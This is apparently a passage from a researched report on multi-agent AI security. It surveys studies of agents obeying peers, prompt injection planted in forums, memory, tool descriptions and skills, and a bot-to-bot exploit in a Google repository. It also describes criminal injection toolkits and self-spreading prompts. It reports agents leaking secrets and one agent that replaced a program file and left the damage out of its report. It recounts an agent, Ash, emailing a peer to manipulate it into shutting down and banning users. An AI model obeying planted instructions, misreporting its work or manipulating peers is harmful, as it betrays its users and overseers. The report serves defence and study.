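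A public key directory doesn't make an agent trustworthy, so sites will want more information about the operator. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard file that describes an agent's identity, purpose, expected traffic and keys. Registries could collect these files so that each site doesn't have to research every agent, but the registries' owners would then influence which agents sites accept. A public comment to NIST by astral100 recommends decentralised identifiers for open networks, alongside the standards that companies use internally. Such identifiers reduce dependence on a central registry, though somebody still has to issue credentials that others trust.

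Signing could be cheaper for a small developer than the alternatives. Many sites recognise known programs by their internet addresses, and Meunier and Major point out that buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. Signing with Web Bot Auth needs only a web address and some software. But an unknown developer with a valid signature may still have to apply to each large platform's recognition programme. Meunier and Major say a missing signature is no evidence against a sender, but they leave each site free to block unsigned requests.

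## Why agents act on what other agents ask

A valid signature can show the purchasing agent whose key signed a request, but the agent still has to decide whether to carry it out. In many experiments, agents agree too easily. Researchers have offered several explanations, and it matters which are right, because an operator can rewrite a careless instruction in minutes but usually can't retrain a model.

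### The proposed explanations

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) suspect in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that when developers train models to refuse harmful requests, the training mainly covers requests from people. A model might then refuse a dangerous command from a user but run the same command for another agent. The researchers infer this from how models behave, not from any study of training data.

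Many systems also depend on agents following instructions. In a typical team, an orchestrator (the agent that divides up a job) sends instructions to subagents. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the subagents carry these out without checking them independently. An operator who builds a team this way has decided that its members should trust the orchestrator. The survey describes attackers who take over a minor subagent and use its place in the team to send instructions to agents above it or at its own level.

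The wording of a message can matter as much as its source. The software around a model labels each passage with a role, such as "user" for a person's request or "tool" for a web page the agent has fetched. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how models represent these roles internally and found that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds, even when the label is different. In one test, attacks that planted text imitating a model's own reasoning succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, compared with almost never in the baseline. This suggests that an agent will often treat a peer's message as an order from the user if it reads like one.

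An agent may also lack the information it needs to refuse. Suppose one agent at the manufacturer reads the supplier's notice and asks a second agent to enter the new account number. The second agent sees a routine internal request and never learns that the number came from outside. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) found that centralised teams often hide harmful objectives this way.

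These explanations could all be true, but they lead to different predictions. If training is the main cause, a model should refuse a command from a user but accept the same command from a peer. If models mainly judge by wording, they should respond the same way to both.

### One command by three routes

Lupinacci and colleagues built agents that could run commands on a computer, then compared three ways of trying to make each one install malware that would give an attacker remote control. Either a user typed the command to install it, a document contained the command in hidden text, or another agent read the document and passed the command on.

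In a later version of the paper, all 18 models tested obeyed a peer, 17 (94.4%) obeyed the command when it came directly from a user, and 15 (83.3%) obeyed the hidden text. The gap between peers and users was much larger in an early version, where 14 of 17 models (82.4%) obeyed a peer but only 7 (41.2%) obeyed a user.

The gap between the share of models that obeyed a peer and the share that obeyed a user therefore shrank from 41 percentage points to less than 6, a difference of one model, Llama 4. The later version is stronger evidence that these models were unsafe with access to a computer, but weaker evidence that they trusted agents more than people. The paper still concludes that models which resist a direct command will run it for a peer, although only Llama 4 did so in the later data. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the hidden text and obeyed the peer, but they also obeyed the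 user.

The scoring makes the routes look somewhat more alike than they were. The researchers tried six versions of the malicious prompt and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked, so most models failed every test. One version worked on all 18 models when a peer sent it and in 85.2% of trials across the three routes, which leaves 28 successes in 36 trials (78%) for the user and document routes together. Peers seem to have had an advantage with this prompt, but the researchers singled it out because it worked so well, which probably exaggerates the gap.

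Even a real advantage wouldn't show that training was the cause. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that trust between agents was the only relevant difference, because they kept the agents' internal structure the same. But in the peer test they told the agent that other agents would call on it "to complete specific operations", which encourages it to cooperate. The command had also passed through another agent, which could have reworded it or dropped some of the suspicious context. A cleaner test would send identical words to the same agent and change only the stated sender.

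Some models didn't need to trust the sender to act on a command. Five of those that obeyed a user ran the command even though they had recognised it as malicious. The researchers attribute this to the prompt's urgent wording and to the agent having a tool for the job. Kavathekar and colleagues' tests of false authority, described earlier, are consistent with this explanation.

These are 2025 results. The 18 models were current in July of that year:

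| Developer | Models tested |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro |
| Mistral | Magistral Medium, Mistral Large, Mistral Small, Devstral |
| Meta | Llama 3.3, Llama 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 30B |
| DeepSeek | An adapted version of R1 |

The latest version of the paper, from 2026, describes additional tests with more restricted tools but reports the same percentages.

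### Tests on 2026 models

Newer studies don't repeat this comparison between users and peers. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what an orchestrator does when its subagents disagree. Three of each orchestrator's four subagents served the user, and the fourth had private instructions to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or seek more control. The study included 27,826 valid runs, with eight models as orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3.

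When the orchestrator received a contradiction of the harmful advice from another subagent, it still acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100%, depending on the model and the software around it. The researchers list 760 runs in which the harmful subagent kept its authority after being contradicted, less than 3% of the total. Often the orchestrator received no objection. Even when it consulted all four subagents, it received no evidence against any of their answers in 48.8% of tasks.

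Labels had a large effect on whose advice the orchestrator received. In some tasks, each subagent was labeled as belonging or not belonging to the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator obtained the harmful subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks with true labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The effect on final actions was smaller. The team followed the harmful answer in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed labels. In the paper's worked examples, the models behind the labels also change, so the labels may not account for all of the difference.

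Proof of identity can backfire here. When Mao and colleagues kept the labels and certified them as genuine, the average harm score rose on all three software platforms they used, from 17.6 to 24.1 on one but by only 0.2 points on another. A certified label makes a subagent more credible without making its advice safer. Hiding the labels reduced most of the weaknesses they measured, but the harm score still rose slightly on two platforms. They tested these remedies with only one model, Minimax-M3.

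*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker posing as somebody the user knew could get money or confidential information from the user's agent. GPT-5.4 played the attacker, and recent models played the agent. On the Chinese-language tasks, the attacker succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B. Every model made less than a third of the checks that the test gave it reason to make.

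The models that checked most weren't the safest. DeepSeek-v4 made 31.6% of the possible checks but fell for 75.0% of the attacks, while GPT-6 made only 13.8% of the possible checks. This may be partly because accomplices confirmed the false story in the hardest tasks. A safety warning in the agent's instructions had a much clearer effect on GPT-5.4, reducing the attacker's success rate from 18.1% to 0.6%. When the attacker added prompt injection, however, it succeeded 45.0% of the time despite the warning. The attacker posed as a human contact, so these results are only indirect evidence about how agents respond to other agents, but they show how much an operator's instructions can change what an agent will agree to.

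### Trust as a setting

An operator can also set an agent's level of trust directly through instructions. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave one agent confidential information and had another ask it for help with a task. They set the first agent's trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and compared what it revealed across 19 invented scenarios and 1,488 conversations. The published prompts express these settings in words, for example by telling a manager's agent that it trusts an employee "very much" or doesn't trust him "at all".

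The researchers expected agents to give more detail as trust rose. If asked for a project's staff costs, an agent with low trust should give only the total. With medium trust it might add the average pay for each job, and with high trust it might list names and salaries. The researchers mainly measured how often an agent revealed more than the task required. The table gives this rate for four models in AgentScope, one of the three frameworks tested.

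| Model | Low trust (0.1) | Medium trust (0.5) | High trust (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The framework also affected how much agents revealed. DeepSeek agents in AutoGen revealed too much in an average of 37.9% of conversations even at low trust, and in 55.7% at high trust. There were exceptions, such as an AutoGen scenario in which the rate fell from 80% to 40% as trust rose. Unexpected or urgent requests produced leaks 41% of the time, compared with 20% for openly malicious ones, which the agents recognised more easily.

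The benefit of cooperation is much less clear. The paper states that higher trust made tasks more successful, and gives Llama's success rates as about 5%, 22% and 71%. These are also Llama's leak rates, and the graph the paper cites for them shows leaks. The paper has no separate measure of whether the agents finished their tasks.

In some scenarios, cooperating means sharing the secret. In one, a warehouse full of gold catches fire and an employee needs the manager's password to help save it. Giving a trusted employee the password may well be the right decision, but the paper's strict scoring would count it as a leak. A trade-off between cooperation and secrecy is plausible, but this experiment can't show how large it is.

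Xu, Qi and colleagues also tried two defences. One splits a secret among several agents, so nobody can recover it from a single conversation. This cut Llama's leak rate from 71% to 38% at high trust but raised it from 5% to 15% at low trust, apparently because the extra messages counted as slight exposure. The other defence, a guardian agent that reviews each answer before it goes out, cut the high-trust rate to 36%.

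### Requests that hide who started them

An agent can't judge a request well if it doesn't know who is behind it. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with OpenClaw agents that arranged meetings for a fictional professor and students. Every agent ran on GPT-5.4 in one set-up, and one agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the other.

In one test, a student wanted to get near a particular person without that person knowing. The student's agent asked a mutual acquaintance's agent to host a gathering, invite the target and keep the student's name out of it. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, this worked in 10% of runs. When the acquaintance's agent ran on Opus 4.8, the target accepted in 20% of runs, but the student's involvement never stayed secret. Many other attempts failed because the student's agent refused to send the request or the acquaintance's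 agent never invited the target. When the deception worked, the target's agent had accepted an ordinary invitation from someone it knew, and the message contained no sign of the deception.

A second test divided the request among several agents. Each student's agent asked when the professor was free on one weekday, and an adversary combined the answers. In every run, with both sets of models, the professor's agent named the events on the calendar as well as the free times. The adversary rebuilt the whole week in 30% to 60% of runs, and the other runs failed because of mistakes in passing on and recording the answers. Each question looked reasonable by itself, but an agent can say when someone is free without naming any of their appointments.

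The agents also accepted false claims about other people's plans. In another test, one agent falsely told another that an appointment in its calendar had been cancelled. The GPT-5.4 agents changed their calendars in every run, while the attack worked in 20% to 30% of runs in the set-up with Opus 4.8. Chugh and colleagues had refined the attack against GPT-5.4, so the results may understate how easily Opus can be deceived. Some agents noted that the claim was unverified but acted on it anyway. Agents refused direct requests to lie, but they would pass on a false statement if their own user presented it as fact.

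### One bot misleading another in a Google repository

The closest thing to a real case comes from Google's public repository for its Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), an August report from the company Pillar Security, describes two kinds of agent working there. One kind read changes that outsiders proposed and added labels and comments. The other could review code or follow more general instructions, but started only when a trusted contributor posted a comment that called it by name.

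The first agent posted its comments from a user account with collaborator status, so the system treated it as a trusted contributor. An outsider could therefore propose a change containing hidden instructions, get the first agent to post a comment, and so trigger the second agent. The first agent ignored Lisichkin's early attempts but complied once the text presented the comment as a normal step in the project's review procedure. This fits the view that an agent judges a request by how it reads.

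Lisichkin tested this sequence in a replica project. In the real repository, another researcher had already made the first agent repeat planted text, but the report doesn't describe anyone using it to start the second agent there.

An attacker could use the second agent to run code and steal an access token. The attacker couldn't use the token to add code to the project, but could use it to edit other people's comments, submit reviews as the bot and change labels. That was enough to forge a record in which a maintainer had asked for a review and the bot had approved the change. Google declined to pay a reward because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious code, but it credited the report and strengthened the repository's protections.

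Google added new automation within days of the first discovery, which opened a more serious route of attack. Anyone who opened an issue, such as a bug report, could get one agent to trigger another that wrote fixes. Lisichkin's demonstration ended with the theft of the bot's long-lived token. The same environment also held a Google API key and a key for a cloud account. Public information doesn't show whether the token could have been used to change the main code. Google said code had to pass an internal import and review step before reaching its codebase. The affected automation was gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July.

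Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The weakness was in production, but the published evidence for the full attack comes from demonstrations, and the report describes no malicious change that reached Google's code. The case also provides little evidence about whether models trust their peers, because the system started the second agent after checking the status of the account that had posted the comment. That status was genuine, but the request came from an outsider. This was another confused deputy, created when the operator gave a bot that reads strangers' text the same standing as a human colleague.

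### Trust that fits the request

An operator could stop many of these attacks by making agents refuse every request from a peer, but then the agents couldn't work together. Agents often struggle to work together even when all of them are honest. In the meeting experiments by Chugh and colleagues, an Opus 4.8 agent that kept a separate context for each conversation failed every time to arrange a meeting with three or more teaching assistants because it couldn't combine their replies. A shared context raised its success rate with seven assistants to 90%, but in the one-to-one meetings it led the agent to send students updates that didn't concern them.

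Some researchers instead adjust trust to each agent's record. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), agents first answer ten test questions, and the system squares each agent's accuracy to get a trust weight. The other agents see these weights and follow the answer whose supporters have the highest total weight. An agent with 90% accuracy has a weight of 0.81, so it can outvote two agents with 60% accuracy, whose weights of 0.36 add up to 0.72. Combined with more resistant agents and larger groups, this method limited attackers' influence while the group continued to collaborate.

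Models can also learn from experience whom to trust. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gave models a history of their dealings with four peers and asked which was the most reliable. On a set of hard science questions, models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly more than 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

A record of correct answers is still weak evidence that a request to change a bank account is legitimate, because an intruder can build up a good record before exploiting it. The attacker in Lisichkin's scenario begins by making genuine contributions to the project.

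The purchasing agent should therefore base its trust on the request as well as the sender. It can accept a new delivery date from a familiar supplier, because a mistake would usually do little harm and soon become obvious. For a new bank account, it should call the number on file and wait for the finance department's approval, however reliable the supplier's agent has been. Chugh and colleagues want groups of agents to agree on rules like these in advance, including who may postpone a meeting. The rules would be part of a "social harness", software that manages an agent's dealings with agents outside its owner's control. They haven't yet measured how much the rules would slow agents down.

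In other tests by Mao and colleagues, requiring a check before any change raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds on one platform and from 132 to 187 on another. The average harm score hardly changed, so a compulsory check does not guarantee safety. Timing made a bigger difference in their main experiment. When the orchestrator had received messages from all four subagents and corrected its course before the first action, the harmful advice still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when the correction came later. A few minutes' delay is reasonable before a change of bank details, but it would be hard to justify for every delivery date.

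## Malicious instructions planted in what agents read

An intruder can attack the purchasing agent without sending it a request. The agent also reads web pages, documents, its own notes and the descriptions of its tools, and anyone who can write in one of these can leave a prompt injection there. The agent may read it weeks later, during a legitimate task, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it.

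### Where an intruder can leave text

The table compares the main places. The details for posts and messages come from Moltbook in early 2026, and those for memory from OpenClaw.

| Place | When the agent reads it | How long it lasts | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | At a check-in, if the post is on the list the agent fetches | Minutes among the newest posts, weeks among the most popular | Anyone with an account |
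| Private message | At a check-in, once the owner has approved the conversation | As long as the conversation stays open | The other agent, or anyone with its key |
| Shared document | Whenever the agent opens it | Until someone edits the text or removes the link | Anyone with permission to edit |
| Long-term memory | On every turn, or when the agent searches it | Until the agent or its owner deletes it | The agent, including at a stranger's suggestion |
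| Tool description | At the start of each session | As long as the tool stays connected | Whoever supplies the tool |
| Skill | When the agent loads it for a task | Until the owner removes it | The skill's author, or anyone who gets the agent to save a file |

Agents may miss a post on a busy forum. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a report by the security research team Zenity Labs, describes how agents read Moltbook in February. By default, an agent checked in every 30 minutes, downloaded a list of suggested activities from the site, and fetched the 15 newest posts. Spam arrived so quickly that an ordinary post could drop off the list of newest posts in less than a minute. Agents also fetched the ten most popular posts, some of which had been there for more than 17 days. A post in the top ten would reach the same agents repeatedly, but Zenity Labs estimated that it would need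 about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to get there.

The list of activities could influence agents more than any post, because they had instructions to follow it. Anyone who gained control of that file could have given orders to every agent that downloaded it. Agents should have given posts less authority, but an audit by Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) found that a published copy of the Moltbook skill contained no instruction to treat posts as untrusted or to ignore commands in them.

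Private messages are harder to send but reach a particular agent. According to Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, an owner had to approve a conversation before it could start. That protection was weak while Moltbook's keys were exposed, because someone with a stolen key could write in a conversation the owner had already approved.

A malicious instruction saved in an agent's memory can keep affecting the agent after the conversation it came from. OpenClaw stores an agent's personality, its operating instructions and facts about its owner in text files, and adds them to the model's context on every turn. Other files hold long-term memories and a daily log. The agent can edit all of these files, as Shapira and colleagues explain. Someone who persuades an agent to remember a false rule can therefore influence later conversations they take no part in. OpenClaw also prompts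 the agent to save important information before it shortens a long conversation, so a hostile message could enter memory even if the intruder never asked the agent to save it. In experiments described in *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents ended up with hostile ideas in their saved memories.

A model learns what each tool does and how to use it from the tool's description, which it normally sees before it starts work and has good reason to follow. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which presents a platform for testing attacks on agents, includes an example of an attack that uses a false description. The attacker added an invented "consistency policy" to the description of a tool for writing files. A user then asked an agent running on GPT-5.4 to extract the documentation from a set of Python files. The agent read five files and wrote the documentation correctly, but it also replaced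 the project's core program file with a single line of placeholder text. Its final report mentioned only the documentation, so the user would have had to open the program file to discover the damage. This single example doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability. Owners often install skills written by strangers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake skills that people had uploaded within days to ClawHub, a site for sharing OpenClaw skills. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools. One reached the front page, and owners followed its instructions to paste in a command that downloaded harmful scripts. Because the attacker deceived the owners, the agent's ability to judge what it read made no difference.

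Attackers can also plant instructions in project folders. *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (The Hacker News, August 2026) describes a flaw in Amazon's coding agent Kiro that let an attacker prepare files that made the agent leak sensitive data once a user opened the folder and messaged the agent. Programmers routinely download other people's projects, so opening such a folder would not seem risky.

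### The constitution that changed

A shared document adds a further problem, because its author can change it after an agent has accepted it. Shapira and colleagues tested this on Ash, the OpenClaw agent that had accepted a false owner in another of their cases. A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner proposed that they write a constitution together, a set of rules for managing a Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where the researcher could keep editing it.

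The researcher then added "holidays", each with its own rules. The rules for Agents' Security Test Day told Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Another holiday allowed Ash to send professional emails on request without asking permission. A third told it to address different users in different styles, such as pirate slang. Shapira and colleagues think that Ash was less likely to be suspicious of a holiday than of a plain rule with the same content.

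Ash acted only after the researcher asked whether it knew what day it was and told it to check the constitution. It then sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email meant to make Flux shut down. The study describes this as an attempt and doesn't report that Flux complied. In another change, the researcher added a table of banned members with invented reasons and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed people from the server, including Shapira.

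Without being told to, Ash also gave the link to other agents that asked about the constitution and explained what the document was for. Any agent that saved the link and followed the rules would have been exposed to any later changes the same researcher made.

Even a careful review at the start wouldn't have protected Ash, because the harmful rules were added later. Ash had in effect let a stranger write its future instructions. A saved copy of the text would have been safer than a link, since later edits wouldn't have changed it.

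A cruder attack in the same study failed. A researcher asked an agent to publish a false system update on a simulated version of Moltbook. The update contained encoded instructions for any agent that read it to email its identifiers to an outside address and spread a rumour that the server was about to lose its data. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised their purpose and refused to post them. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image. The study tested each approach only a few times, so it can't show that slow persuasion generally works better than disguised commands, but the difference is consistent with what Zenity Labs later saw on the real Moltbook.

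### How much of Moltbook was malicious

*When Agents Talk* (2026), by the security research company 10a Labs, is the largest study of hostile content on the site. It covers 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts, all from Moltbook's first 17 days. The researchers used a language model to sort the posts into classes and checked a sample of about 400. They classed 18.28% of the posts as harmful in some way.

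Most of that figure has little to do with attacks on agents. Toxic posts, such as insults and hate speech, made up 3.7% of the total. Another 12.88% were "manipulative", a class that includes flattery, appeals to fear, hostility to humans and demands for obedience. Only 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, were explicitly malicious. The remaining 0.22% was unclassified. 10a Labs warns that the manipulative class may be too broad, and the model and the human reviewers disagreed most often about it. A forum full of agents role-playing prophets and revolutionaries would produce many manipulative posts without anyone trying to attack a reader.

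The malicious class is more reliable, because a security specialist reviewed its posts. Some urged agents to save a skill from an unknown server, run a command, or reveal their API keys. Others offered free access to a language model through the attacker's server, which would have let the attacker read everything the agent sent and alter the replies. But the class also includes ordinary fraud. Its largest group was a trading-signal scam from two accounts, and the second largest was false predictions that civilisation would collapse.

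However, the 1.48% may leave out many injections. On 31 January, two accounts that probably had the same operator published 1,884 posts, 1,018 of them in a single minute, with a friendly greeting and a hidden, fake system instruction to upvote and follow. If the model had classed these near-identical posts as malicious, they should have formed by far the largest group in that class, but the largest group had only about 207 posts. Unless the researchers removed duplicates before grouping, the model must have put most of the 1,884 in another class.

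An earlier estimate comes from *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, by the Simula researchers mentioned above (Riegler and Gautam, 2026). They examined 19,802 posts from the site's first three days and found instructions aimed at agents in 506 of them, or 2.6%. Of the 2,812 comments they also examined, 28 contained commands for the site's programming interface, and one account wrote 17 of those. Riegler and Gautam therefore attribute 61% of such attempts to a single actor, which is correct but based on very few comments. The methods section doesn't explain how they identified the 506 posts, so other researchers can't easily tell what the method would have missed.

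*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a master's student's study based on keyword searches, gives a much higher estimate. It reports injections in 18.85% of a first collection and 10.07% of a larger one, a difference Keane attributes to one very active account. But the published counts for the first collection are 4,209 injections among 47,735 items, or 8.8%, so the rate rose slightly in the larger collection rather than fell. Keane also counts embedded advertising as injection, and a search for phrases used in attacks will also find posts that only discuss attacks.

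| Study | Material | Share | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, first three days | 2.6% | Posts with instructions aimed at agents |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, first 17 days | 1.48% | Explicitly malicious posts, including scams |
| 10a Labs | The same posts | 18.28% | Toxic, manipulative and malicious posts together |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | 10.07% | Keyword matches, including advertising |

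Even the lowest of these shares is high for a program that reads all day. An agent that fetched 15 new posts every half hour would see 720 a day, and at a rate of 1.48%, about 11 of them would be malicious. The actual number would vary widely because much of the hostile material arrived in bursts.

### Agents that acted on what they read

None of these studies shows that an agent obeyed a malicious post. 10a Labs says it measured exposure and did not try to measure compromise. Riegler and Gautam conclude that the manipulation techniques were "effective", but they counted attempts, not agents that complied. High scores on hostile posts don't prove that agents obeyed them either, because outsiders could have inflated the votes.

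The best evidence that agents acted on planted posts comes from Zenity Labs. The team wanted agents to follow a link to its website, which only recorded each visitor's internet address. It first tested posts on its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. These agents mostly ignored standard injection phrases, and they skipped or downvoted anything that looked like spam. They responded much better to stories that raised an open question and to posts about the files and check-ins that agents use, both of which looked like ordinary contributions to the forum.

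The team then published many variations through the Sybil accounts described earlier. In less than a week, the website received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Zenity Labs counts each address as a separate agent, but some visitors may have been people or ordinary web crawlers, and one agent can use several addresses. In its conclusion, Zenity Labs mentions only hundreds of active agents.

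Following a link is also a small request. An agent that browses a forum has to open links to do its job, but it might well refuse to run a program or send money. Still, the experiment shows that an outsider could get many agents to contact a server the outsider chose. An attacker could use this as a first step, then give the agents further instructions through the server, where the forum's moderators would never see them.

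A Tenable researcher got weaker results after joining Moltbook with a home-made program and posing as an agent. The researcher tried to get other agents to describe their computers and run a command, but reports "minimal success" and saw no sign that attackers were taking over agents in large numbers. Agents did volunteer some details about their owners, such as first names and hobbies. The researcher's second post immediately drew three spam replies, two of which asked the newcomer to run a command, so a real agent in the same position would have faced the same attack.

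In Simula's account of its research, Gautam describes the danger more strongly: "Agents are very naïve. They do what they are told." Agents sometimes did, but those in Zenity Labs' tests refused most of the crude instructions they saw. How often an attack succeeds depends on the model and how much effort the attacker puts into the text.

### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition that measured this. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with help from several AI developers and from government institutes in Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

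Each attempt started midway through a conversation in which a user had given an agent an ordinary job, such as checking email or fixing a program. The attacker controlled the text in one place the agent would read, such as an email, a product review or a code comment. To win, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

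Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper limit on this kind of attack, because the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The researchers had also asked developers to switch off any extra filters. But other features of the competition pushed the rates down. An attack usually counted as a failure if the agent carried out the harmful action but then told the user about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. Each of the participants' many rough drafts also counted as an attempt.

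A real intruder would use only their most effective text. When the researchers reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, the same text worked again on the same model at least half the time. Strong attacks also transferred between models, and the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. An intruder can post such a text once on a forum where many agents run on similar models, so a success rate of 0.5% per attempt is a poor guide to how many of those agents would comply.

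The researchers also used language models to label the tactics in each attempt. Participants posed as an administrator, a developer, the user or another trusted party in about 41% of attempts, and 3.4% of those succeeded, which is close to the overall average. The most successful tactic, planting fake reasoning that looked like the model's own, worked 4.3% of the time. Faking earlier messages between the user and the agent worked 3.7% of the time, and emotional appeals worked 1.6% of the time.

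These differences are small, and a typical attempt combined about four tactics, so they can't show how much a claim of authority adds. They do suggest that claiming authority doesn't reliably work. Kavathekar and colleagues found success rates of around 80% for false authority, but they tested older models and didn't count an attacker's failed drafts.

The Decoder reports another test, in which a tester named Valbuena ran an automated tool called ZeroLeaks against OpenClaw with Gemini 3 Pro, and 91% of the tool's injections succeeded. ZeroLeaks scored OpenClaw 2 out of 100 with Gemini 3 Pro and 39 with Claude Opus 4.5. This is one person's test with its own scoring, and its 91% isn't comparable with the competition's percentages. In the competition researchers' follow-up, which used attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini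 2.5 Pro.

Several of the competition's models are now a few releases old, and newer models may resist these particular texts. Attackers will also write new texts, so Gray Swan AI plans to repeat the competition regularly.

### Use outside research

Planted instructions have also appeared on the ordinary web. In April, Google and the security company Forcepoint published separate evidence, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google searched a collection that grows by 2 to 3 billion pages a month and includes blogs, forums and comment sections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten examples described by Forcepoint, whose aims included committing financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys.

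*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), a report from the summer, covers research by the security company Zscaler, which found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The threat is similar to the one facing the purchasing agent, except that the attacker waits for any agent with a wallet to visit. Finding such a page does not prove that an agent has paid.

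In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, published in August, Underhill (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this purpose. The article draws on Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from July. Proofpoint found sellers on closed criminal forums offering programs that put injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, so buyers no longer need to know how to write an injection. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

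The methods are simple. One program writes the instruction in white text on a white background, which a person can't see but an email assistant will read. The calendar version puts it in what looks like a meeting agenda. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an agent that summarises the owner's week may read the instruction before the owner accepts or even notices the meeting. One sample instruction is to upload financial data and then delete the text. Sellers also plan to put instructions in online advertisements, including the written descriptions attached to images.

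Proofpoint calls these tools experimental, and it hasn't seen criminals use the email method regularly or on a large scale. One of the sample PDFs has its instruction where an agent might never process it. Proofpoint suspects that most criminals have had little reason to change their methods, because deceiving people still works well. The advertisements are therefore good evidence that criminals are interested, but they do little to show that the products work.

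Some attackers have gone beyond advertising. Proofpoint cites a scam page that the research group Unit 42 found earlier in 2026, which contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it as an advertisement. In September, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) described an injection inside a hacking group's malicious script. The text about nuclear weapons was presumably meant to make a security analyst's AI model refuse to examine the rest. Both attackers were trying to get past an AI system that was checking their work, which is easier than making an agent hand over money.

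Not every attack in these reports depends on planted text. The July article *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a finding by the company Manifold Security about Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could fake a click by the user and start one of nine built-in tasks, including some that read the user's email, documents and calendar. The assistant didn't check whether the click was real. An injection filter wouldn't have detected the attack, because the extension impersonated the user instead of planting text.

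What an attacker gains depends on what the agent can do, so the same hidden sentence might spoil a summary or empty an account. In a blog post quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani writes that a browser assistant that can only summarise pages is a low risk, while an agent that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a valuable target.

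## How a false message spreads and how it is corrected

A planted message does more damage if the agent that reads it passes it on. Some messages contain an instruction to repeat them, so every agent that obeys becomes a new sender. Others contain a false claim that honest agents accept as true and repeat. If the purchasing agent accepts the false notice about the supplier's bank account, it may give the new account number to a payments agent, which then reports it to a bookkeeping agent, with all three only doing their normal jobs.

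### Instructions that agents pass on

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) examined malicious prompts that spread between the agents in a team. Each prompt instructs an agent to do what the attacker wants and to include the prompt in its own messages. Two papers from earlier that year had demonstrated similar spread, one with a malicious image and the other with an AI email assistant.

An instruction keeps spreading only if each agent that obeys it causes, on average, more than one other agent to obey. In Gray Swan AI's competition, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, each affected agent would have to reach more than 200 new readers, which is impossible in a small team but plausible on a popular forum. If an instruction works more than half the time, each affected agent has to reach only two new readers.

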